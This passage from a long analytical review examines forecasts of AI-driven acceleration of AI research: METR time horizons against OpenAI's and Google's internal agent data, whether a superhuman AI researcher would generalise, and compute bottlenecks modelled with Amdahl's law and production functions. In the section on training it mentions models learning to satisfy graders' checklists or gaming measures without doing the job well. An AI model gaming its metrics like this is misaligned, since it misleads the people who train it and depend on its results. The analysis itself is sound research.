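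Tests at this length are expensive. METR has typically asked about four people to attempt each task, which for a 40-hour task means 160 hours of professional time, and many attempts fail. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Test makers can save money by guessing the human times, but then the scale is no longer based on measurements. They can also convert results from other benchmarks into human time. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes its own way of doing this, warns that METR's earlier conversions become more fragile as benchmarks become more varied and open-ended.

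Kinniment and colleagues also gave AI some tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a test is a normal part of an AI researcher's job, so the first result bears directly on whether AI can take over AI research. It is little help in predicting when that might happen, because a score of zero gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. Sayash Kapoor, one of the main proponents of the "normal technology" view, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised by the results.

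Measurement problems can also make AI agents look less capable than they are. Cotra noted in March that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested, though both projects had unusually clear specifications.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

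OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, examines how the company's own researchers use AI agents. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure was 23% in March.

Agents' success rates vary widely between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). This doesn't fully fit the idea that AI does well wherever a computer can check the answer. Code is easier to check than most things, but an AI company's inference software is large and complicated, and an agent has to understand many parts of it to change one.

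Google has begun to release similar data in the documentation for its Gemini 4 model. Naam's ratios imply that Google's agents have an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes on internal work, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's.

### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these internal figures with what the benchmarks would predict. The calculation has three steps:

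1. Take the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of a company's model.
2. Convert the score into the 80% time horizon that such a model should have on METR's tasks.
3. Divide that by the 80% time horizon on the company's own delegated work.

Naam uses the ECI to link the two kinds of data. He gives his results mainly as ratios, but he also puts the best model of 1 September at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. OpenAI's figure is therefore about 12 minutes (26.7 hours divided by 133). The other lengths in the table follow in the same way.

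| 80% time horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's own delegated work | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Predicted from the ECI score of the company's model | about 6.6 hours (33 times longer) | about 6.2 hours (41 times longer) |
| In the *AI 2027* scenario | about 22 hours (111 times longer) | about 17 hours (114 times longer) |
| Predicted for the best model of 1 September 2026 | 26.7 hours (133 times longer) | 26.7 hours (177 times longer) |

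The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest, because they compare a company's model with that company's own experience. The larger ratios also include the difference between that model and the best one available, or between the real world and a scenario.

A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If time horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, real work is about 18 months behind the test. A constant 18-month delay would move a forecast from 2027 to 2028 or 2029, which doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. But Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecasts, so this claim matters more than the ratio.

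### Three objections

Naam lists three objections from readers. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index, unlike a time horizon, isn't tied to any outside unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so a one-point gain may represent a larger improvement in one part of the scale than in another. A small error in the score could therefore become a large one when converted into hours.

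Naam's method seems to work in this case. METR's update suggests that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. If the 80% time horizon is still four to six times shorter, it is between seven and ten hours, close to the 6.6 hours that Naam's method gives for OpenAI. Using METR's own result instead of the ECI estimate would make the ratio slightly larger.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and there is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump, only by leaving out its unreleased models.

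Anthropic's lead matters for the forecasts because a software intelligence explosion could begin at a single company, but it can't explain why OpenAI's agents do worse on OpenAI's work than OpenAI's test scores predict. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its agents show the same gap. The company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double the pace of its own progress.

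The last objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might leave out a fact the agent can't find, or ask for an experiment that can't work. Impossible tasks would lower the 80% time horizon much more than the 50% one. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, even an agent that completes nearly all the others stays below 80%, however short the tasks are. The table shows how much the time horizons shrink if METR's usual curve describes success on the remaining tasks.

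| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% time horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 50% time horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 20% | no 80% time horizon exists | 1.8 |

If 19% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, that would explain almost all of Naam's ratio of 33, but not the 46% success rate on longer tasks. A model with an 80% time horizon of 6.6 hours should finish about 89% of tasks that take just under three hours. Impossible tasks alone would lower that to 46% only if they made up almost half of the total. Naam's choice of the 80% level therefore makes the gap look larger than it would at 50%, but there is a gap at both levels.

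### Whose hours?

METR and OpenAI probably mean different things by a three-hour task. METR counts the time a newcomer would need, while OpenAI counts the time needed by researchers who already know the company's code and methods.

Familiarity with a codebase can greatly affect how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own coding tasks to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the staff's times predicted.

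If the same factor applies at OpenAI, a task that takes a researcher just under three hours would take a contractor between 14 and 51 hours. With a 50% time horizon of 33 hours (five times 6.6), agents would finish between 41% and 68% of such tasks according to METR's curve, a range that includes OpenAI's 46%. The factor would also raise the 12-minute figure to between one and 3.6 hours and lower the ratio from 33 to between two and seven. A modest share of impossible tasks could explain the remaining gap.

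The factor of 5 to 18 comes from a small set of coding jobs at one organisation, so this calculation only shows that OpenAI's results and METR's could both be right. Naam still makes a strong practical point, which is that a company wanting to replace its researchers has to compare AI with those researchers rather than newcomers. Anyone who reads that AI can do "a week of work" and takes this to mean a week of an OpenAI researcher's time is badly overestimating what agents can do. Lifland set his ten-year threshold for a superhuman coder partly to allow for such differences.

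### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's success rates give some reason to doubt that the gap is growing. They rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length, which implies that the 50% time horizon grew 3.4-fold to sixfold. The lower figure uses METR's usual curve, and the higher one uses the flatter curve that fits both the 46% and Naam's 12 minutes. If the rise took the seven months from March to October, the time horizon doubled every 2.7 to 4 months, about as fast as on METR's tasks.

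The slower growth Naam found covers a shorter period, June to October, and uses the 80% success level. Impossible tasks could explain part of the difference, because they hold down the 80% time horizon even when the model is improving quickly. The 80% time horizons also fall between two and 30 minutes. If the time humans take predicts difficulty as poorly in that range as Nguyen and Fithian found it does on METR's tasks, a small change in the success rate could greatly raise or lower the time horizon.

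Researchers also have good reason to delegate harder work as models improve. A researcher who gave agents only routine three-hour jobs in March might have trusted them with harder jobs of the same length by October. The success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability, which could partly explain Naam's growing gap.

The same habit makes the success rate look too high. Researchers presumably keep the work they don't expect an agent to manage, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and none of that work counts towards the 46%. Agents would probably finish a smaller share of all the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers do.

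### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use the same AI model, with the same tools and computing budget, on both test tasks and real ones. The real tasks would be a random sample of an AI company's research work, including jobs that people normally keep for themselves. The company would record how long each task takes one of its own researchers and a skilled newcomer. METR's experiment with its own code did this on a small scale.

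People would also have to attempt the real tasks with only the instructions and files that the agent received. That would show how many of the tasks are impossible. It would also allow a fair comparison between the agents' failure rate and people's, which is needed since METR's human testers failed in almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks. METR leaves those failures out when it calculates a task's length. When ErnestScribbler accounted for them, AI time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

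Test tasks and real research tasks also need the same standard of success. If a program scores the test tasks while researchers judge the real ones by whether they can use the result, part of any gap in success rates will come from the researchers' stricter standard. Researchers could review a sample of the test solutions by the standard they apply to their own team's work.

To find out whether the gap is growing, a company could save a few hundred real tasks from one month, along with the code and instructions as they were at the time, and give them to each new model. It would have to keep the finished work out of the models' training data. The tasks would stay the same even as researchers became more willing to delegate, so any change in the success rate would come from the agents.

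## Would an AI that excels at AI research soon excel at everything else?

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could still be a poor lawyer, manager or film editor, but the forecasts of November 2026 allow only a few months between a SAR and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Tadepalli explains that people with long timelines expect something outside AI research, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, to hold the systems back at this step. Tadepalli finds that plausible but takes no firm side.

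Part of the gap may be a matter of definition. Ryan, a commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, expects that an AI able to fully automate AI research will probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. If so, a SAR would already be most of the way to TED-AI. But TED-AI wouldn't arrive any sooner, because if AI is slow to acquire some of the skills, that delay would come before the SAR instead of after it.

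### Why training favours checkable tasks

A model trained by reinforcement learning on a programming problem can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon, and a test program scores each one in seconds. A business strategy may take years to score, and by then luck and other people's decisions will have affected the result. Forecasters call such work hard to check, or "fuzzy".

AI companies deal with this by buying exercises that imitate professional work. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which an investor borrows heavily to buy a company in another country. A supplier hires an expert in such deals to build a simulated office with documents and spreadsheets, set a task and write down what a successful answer must contain. AI companies buy thousands of these exercises, and invertedpassion puts the size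 of the industry at $10 billion.

The expert's list only approximates good work, so a model can learn to satisfy the list without doing the job well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Still, the difference between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks is one of degree. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that the usual training methods also work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. Todd thinks sceptics mistake AI's weaker performance on these tasks for a lack of improvement, and that AI is only a couple of years behind in these fields.

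### The case for data from real use

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would not soon produce superintelligence in other fields if it were cut off from the economy.

Reed starts from how uneven AI's abilities are. Models outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to work as lawyers. He concludes that models get good at whatever they have a chance to practise, and he sees little sign of a single general ability developing underneath. He finds support in how suppliers build exercises for models. At Mechanize, one of these suppliers, an engineer spends about a week on an exercise that repairs one failure in a leading model.

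Reed thinks most fields have hardly any material for an AI to practise on. Programmers have left behind an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself, while other professions have mostly left descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Methods that learn more from each example do not help where there are no examples. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

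Reed doubts that the AI researchers could simulate the missing practice, partly because they couldn't tell whether a score on a simulated test reflected real skill. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product before it goes on sale, a point Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

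If Reed is right, the second clock can't run far ahead of the third. AI would master law or management only as firms used it in those fields and shared the results. Slow adoption would then delay both superintelligence and its benefits.

The argument is strongest where success depends on how other people react, as in politics or sales. It is weaker where existing records include both the problem and the outcome. For example, hospitals often learn what was wrong with a patient, courts publish their judgments, and markets record prices. Reed's isolated data centre is also an extreme case, since AI companies already sell their models to businesses and could learn from that use if the customers agreed.

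*AI 2027* has drawn a similar complaint about a passage on a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, a model gets a better answer by working longer on a problem or splitting it into parts. Developers then train the model to give that better answer straight away, and repeat the process. The scenario notes that early versions have worked for years on mathematics and code, and has models in early 2027 become good enough at judging "more subjective things" for the method to work on many other tasks. One paper it links to tested the idea on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and left real-world tasks to future work. The scenario cited that paper only as an early, minor success, so the citation is at most a minor fault, but it leaves the jump to subjective judgement without evidence.

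### How a superhuman researcher could get around the shortage

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) makes the best case for the other side while accepting much of the sceptics' evidence. Patel, a podcaster, agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but it can't work as his video editor. It is also far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and Patel expects automated AI research to make that much progress in a single year.

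For skill at AI research to lead to general ability, the research needs checkable goals that track that ability. Patel's suggestions include how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Researchers already use the first to judge pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that turning vague aims into measures that models can't game is most of the work of building general AI.

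Patel replies that improvements found on narrow tests tend to help with other tasks too. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also works for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them in many other fields.

A superhuman AI researcher might also make better data without leaving the laboratory. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training. Most of the improvement in public data sets came from better ways of filtering data and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without knowing law or medicine. Reed also thinks data has mattered more than algorithms, but disagrees with Patel about who can produce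 the data that AI needs next. The study doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it covered learning from text, whereas Reed is worried about skills that models acquire by practising.

The most valuable advance would be an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. A new employee can become useful within months, after far fewer examples than a model needs. An AI with that ability could enter a field with little data and learn the rest on the job. Reed answers that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. Patel's video games are varied but not very realistic, and nobody yet knows whether an AI that learns games quickly would also learn hospital management quickly.

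Better graders would also help, since judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. So far, models are weak graders of research ideas. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals and discussed their disagreements. *TASTE* uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one, and estimates that another researcher would make the same choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 made the same choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that used it to score proposals in training would reward the wrong one in about four cases out of ten.

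### Bodkin's model

Ron Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, put numbers on this disagreement. His model adapts the one Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026, and it follows a research idea through three steps:

1. An AI company tests ideas in small experiments and picks the best result.
2. It tries that idea at full scale, where only part of the gain survives.
3. The company's test scores go up, but they only partly reflect what it really wants, such as a model that does useful work. Bodkin calls the strength of this link "validity".

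Suppose a small experiment raises a score by 10 points. If 60% of the gain survives at full scale, the full-scale score rises by 6 points. If half of that rise reflects better real work, the company has gained 3 points of real improvement.

AI can practise judging which ideas will scale, because each full-scale run shows clearly whether they did. Judging real value is much harder to practise, because measurements are poor, models find ways to game them, and the proper test is actual use. Bodkin therefore has the two skills improve at different rates.

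He expresses the rates in standard deviations of research taste among people. If taste follows a bell curve, an average researcher who improves by 3 standard deviations ends up ahead of all but about one in 740 colleagues, and one who improves by 0.5 ends up ahead of 69%. Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for judging what will scale but assumes only 0.5 for judging real value. This moves the forecast date for TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029.

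Learning six times more slowly adds only 20 months because Bodkin counts in years of progress at the 2025 pace, each of which takes less calendar time as AI speeds up research. The table shows how long an AI would need to gain 3 standard deviations if progress ran at a steady multiple of that pace.

| Speed of AI progress (2025 = 1) | At 3 standard deviations per year of 2025-pace progress | At 0.5 standard deviations |
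|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 72 months |
| 1.7 | 7 months | 42 months |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 7 months |

In Bodkin's model the speed of progress keeps rising, so an AI with poor judgement about real value still catches up fairly soon. Someone who agrees with Reed should reject that part of the model. If AI learns about real value by waiting for customers, patients or courts to respond, its judgement will improve only as fast as those responses arrive, and faster research inside the company won't speed that up much. The top row of the table would then apply throughout, and gaining those 3 standard deviations would take six years. The answer depends more on whether feedback from the world can speed up along with AI research than on whether the right rate is 0.5 or, say, 1.

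The rate of 0.5 is an assumption. The nearest thing to a measurement is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested models' taste, or how well they design experiments. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and the same AI coder ran them on a single chip so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models' taste has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

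Jaffe and Sherburn also looked at final scores, regardless of how much computing time a model had used, and found no acceleration. Models now reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their best results is improving at the old rate. By design, all eight tasks have quick, clear scores, so the experiment covers Bodkin's first step but doesn't test real value. If taste on these tasks reflects taste in real AI research, the recent trend would move the AI Futures Model's median for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

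### How broad was AI's progress in 2026?

In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert expected language models to master some new tasks that year outside programming and command-line computer use, but found it unclear which ones. There are now results from quite a few fields, though it is hard to tell whether models improved there through transfer, where skills carry over from other training, or because companies trained them for each field separately. Companies reveal little about their training data, so outsiders usually have to guess. Transfer would favour a short step from SAR to TED-AI, whereas if each field needs its own training, even a SAR would have to find data for one field after another.

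**Mathematics.** Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. Patel thinks this progress leans towards finding counterexamples, but djbinder found that counterexamples make up a smaller share of AI's results than of human ones.

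Mathematics shows how far training can go when answers are checkable, since a proof is either right or wrong. But the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies want whatever makes models better and care little about theory. That is a good reason to expect a SAR sooner, but it is hardly evidence about what happens in other fields afterwards.

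Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which Microsoft tested a diagnostic system that asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Diagnosis takes judgement, but these cases had known answers, so the system's answers could be checked. Microsoft also built the system for this kind of work, so the result fits separate progress in medicine at least as well as it fits skills transferring from another field. It does suggest that AI can make a lot of progress in a field with good records before anyone uses it in practice.

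Forecasters learn the answers to their questions weeks or months later, and no simulation can supply them early. Nevertheless, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026, AFP reported. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in the spring of 2025. These results count against the view that AI improves only where feedback is quick. They are weaker evidence that skills transfer from one domain to another, since developers can tune their bots on thousands of old questions whose answers they know.

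Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. Graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost all the leading models released in 2026 to his. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, which gave the models the advantage of newer methods. The graders still found the models' research questions much less valuable than Snyder's. AI companies have little commercial reason to train models for political science, so the improvement in study design is one of the better candidates for transfer from other skills, perhaps statistics and programming.

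**Law and philosophy.** Todd's examples show that two fields where work is hard to check can develop differently. On Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Spending on legal AI roughly tripled during the year, which gives companies a strong incentive to train models specifically for law. Philosophy has no such market, yet models have steadily come closer to experts' ratings of more than a thousand conceptual arguments on a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research. This progress looks more like transfer. The models still trail the experts, as they did when Kinniment and colleagues had them grade philosophical arguments, and on the trend since 2023 they would catch up in the first half of 2028. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds of TED-AI by the end of 2027, which would require faster progress.

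AI lags furthest behind in work where someone first has to decide what is worth doing, such as METR's task of designing new tests for AI. It may be even harder to train AI to choose research questions than to design tests. The human graders in Hall and Myers's study showed no consistent agreement about which questions were valuable. Where experts disagree that much, training has no clear target, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that an AI had surpassed them.

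## Can limited computing power stop AI from speeding up AI research?

AI companies can copy AI systems that do research much faster than they can get chips for experiments, so many critics expect automated research to speed up for a while and then reach a limit set by computing power. Most forecasters accept this limit but disagree about whether research would by then be twice as fast or a hundred times as fast. The main attempt to measure this produced two contradictory results.

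### Amdahl's law and *AI 2027*

The simplest version of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 0.8 weeks and the rest still takes two, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time at all, the other two weeks would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

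One critic called *AI 2027* a bet against this law. The forecast behind the scenario predicted that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5 times faster and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would make it 25 times faster, with speedups of 250 and 2,000 times for later systems. But AI research includes many activities besides experiments, such as cleaning data, designing tests and supervising training runs. Suppose there are 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI helps little with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster.

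The *AI 2027* team had already answered a simpler version of this objection. They argued that an AI that ran experiments slowly but chose them extremely well could still more than double the pace of research, because the company would learn more from each experiment. The critic replied that not every bottleneck would be this easy to work around.

A better answer came from a commenter, and one of the scenario's authors endorsed it. By the 2025 definition, a SAR does the whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times faster. Even if it only matches people at the ten hardest activities, those activities also go 30 times faster. The critic conceded the point and said the real disagreement was about how long AI would take to get from superhuman coding to a SAR. (The answer is weaker under the 2026 definition, which doesn't require any particular speed.)

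Amdahl's law is therefore a good objection to large speedups while people still do part of the research. Once AI does all of it, computing is the part that doesn't speed up, because faster thinking doesn't make chips calculate faster. The commenter agreed that this could be a serious limit.

### How well can labour replace computing power?

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a job stays exactly as slow however much help arrives. AI research may be more flexible, since good researchers can plan experiments that need less computing power. Economists describe this kind of flexibility with a production function:

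*Y* = [*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is experimental compute, the computing power a company spends on research experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight *a* sets how much labour matters relative to compute, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), and when it is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

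If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so *Y* approaches a ceiling of (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ). The table shows how much faster progress becomes when *a* is 0.5.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
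| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

At ρ = −1 the formula is Amdahl's law again. Half the time goes on thinking and half on computing, and extra labour can remove only the thinking time. At −0.5, researchers can make up for some of the missing compute by planning better, but this can't make progress more than about four times faster. At −0.2 there is still a ceiling, but a company would need more than a million times its present labour to get close to it. At 0 there is no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in labour multiplies the speed of progress by 3.2.

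The rows differ little at first. Ten times the labour makes progress between 1.8 and 3.2 times faster, so we can't tell which row is right from a modest early speedup, such as the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic. The ceiling is also sensitive to *a*, which gets much less attention than ρ. At ρ = −0.2, lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the ceiling from 32 to 13, and raising it to 0.6 increases the ceiling to 98.

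According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100. Epoch AI has used an elasticity of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. But manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, and it would be much better to measure the elasticity in AI research itself.

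### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to do this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 company-years of data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives the elasticity.

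In the first version, *K* is the amount of research compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute and that limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. In the second version, *K* is the number of experiments a company can run at about the scale of its largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

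The same spending can support either answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay flat, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys 30 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity is log 30 / log 10, or about 1.5, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. Now suppose the company's largest training runs also became 100 times bigger. An experiment at the scale of the largest runs now costs ten times as much, and the company runs 70% fewer of them per researcher. It spends three times as much per researcher on these experiments even though each one is more expensive, presumably because it can't do without them. The elasticity is now about 0.5.

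Which of the two versions is closer to the truth depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one, the first version is closer.

Both estimates are uncertain. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant throughout the decade, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three.

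The first estimate is also fragile. Whitfill and Wu describe it as robust to every check they tried, but it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, slightly below the value of 1 that separates a bottleneck from no bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

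Better evidence would have to come from inside the AI companies. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, compute is a bottleneck.

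### Why Forethought expects a weaker bottleneck

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, considers limited compute one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think it succeeds. He mostly argues that estimates from other industries overstate how much limited compute would slow progress.

Those estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two. Automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times.

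Estimates of ρ also depend on how long firms have to adjust. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well until it reorganises, and studies that cover longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They would also choose the research that suits them best. If large training runs stall for lack of chips, they could concentrate on better data or on tools that help existing models work through longer tasks.

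Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. *K* would then grow along with *L*, and the original argument would fail because it assumed that *K* was fixed.

The usual reply is that more efficient software also lets the company train better models, so the number of experiments it can run on models *near the frontier* stays the same. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence for one near 1, because the leading companies were also doubling or tripling their staff every year, and the extra people may have only just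 made up for the drop in experiments.

His last argument relies on intuition. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones early, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. His judgment would rule out most of the economists' estimates. But anyone who expects a tight bottleneck will have the opposite intuition, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

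*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, uses a thought experiment to support large speedups. With only a tenth as many researchers, it argues, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of what happens when labour increases. In the formula, losing nine-tenths of the labour cuts progress to 32% of its present pace at ρ = 0 and to 18% at ρ = −1. The loss is greater where the bottleneck is tighter because labour has become the scarce input.

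Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At those values, limited compute would barely slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion, though it could stop the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, within a year, better software alone will have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 100,000.

### When does progress speed itself up?

Even without a compute bottleneck, automated research could speed up once and then slow down as improvements become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback loop of AI improving AI software could be strong enough to prevent that slowdown.

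Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. When *r* is 2, doubling the effort doubles efficiency twice, so the company can run four times as many AI researchers. When *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort lets it run only about 1.4 times as many, and progress slows down.

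Chan and colleagues work out how fast this could be. They use almost the same formula for software growth as the AI Futures Model:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ,

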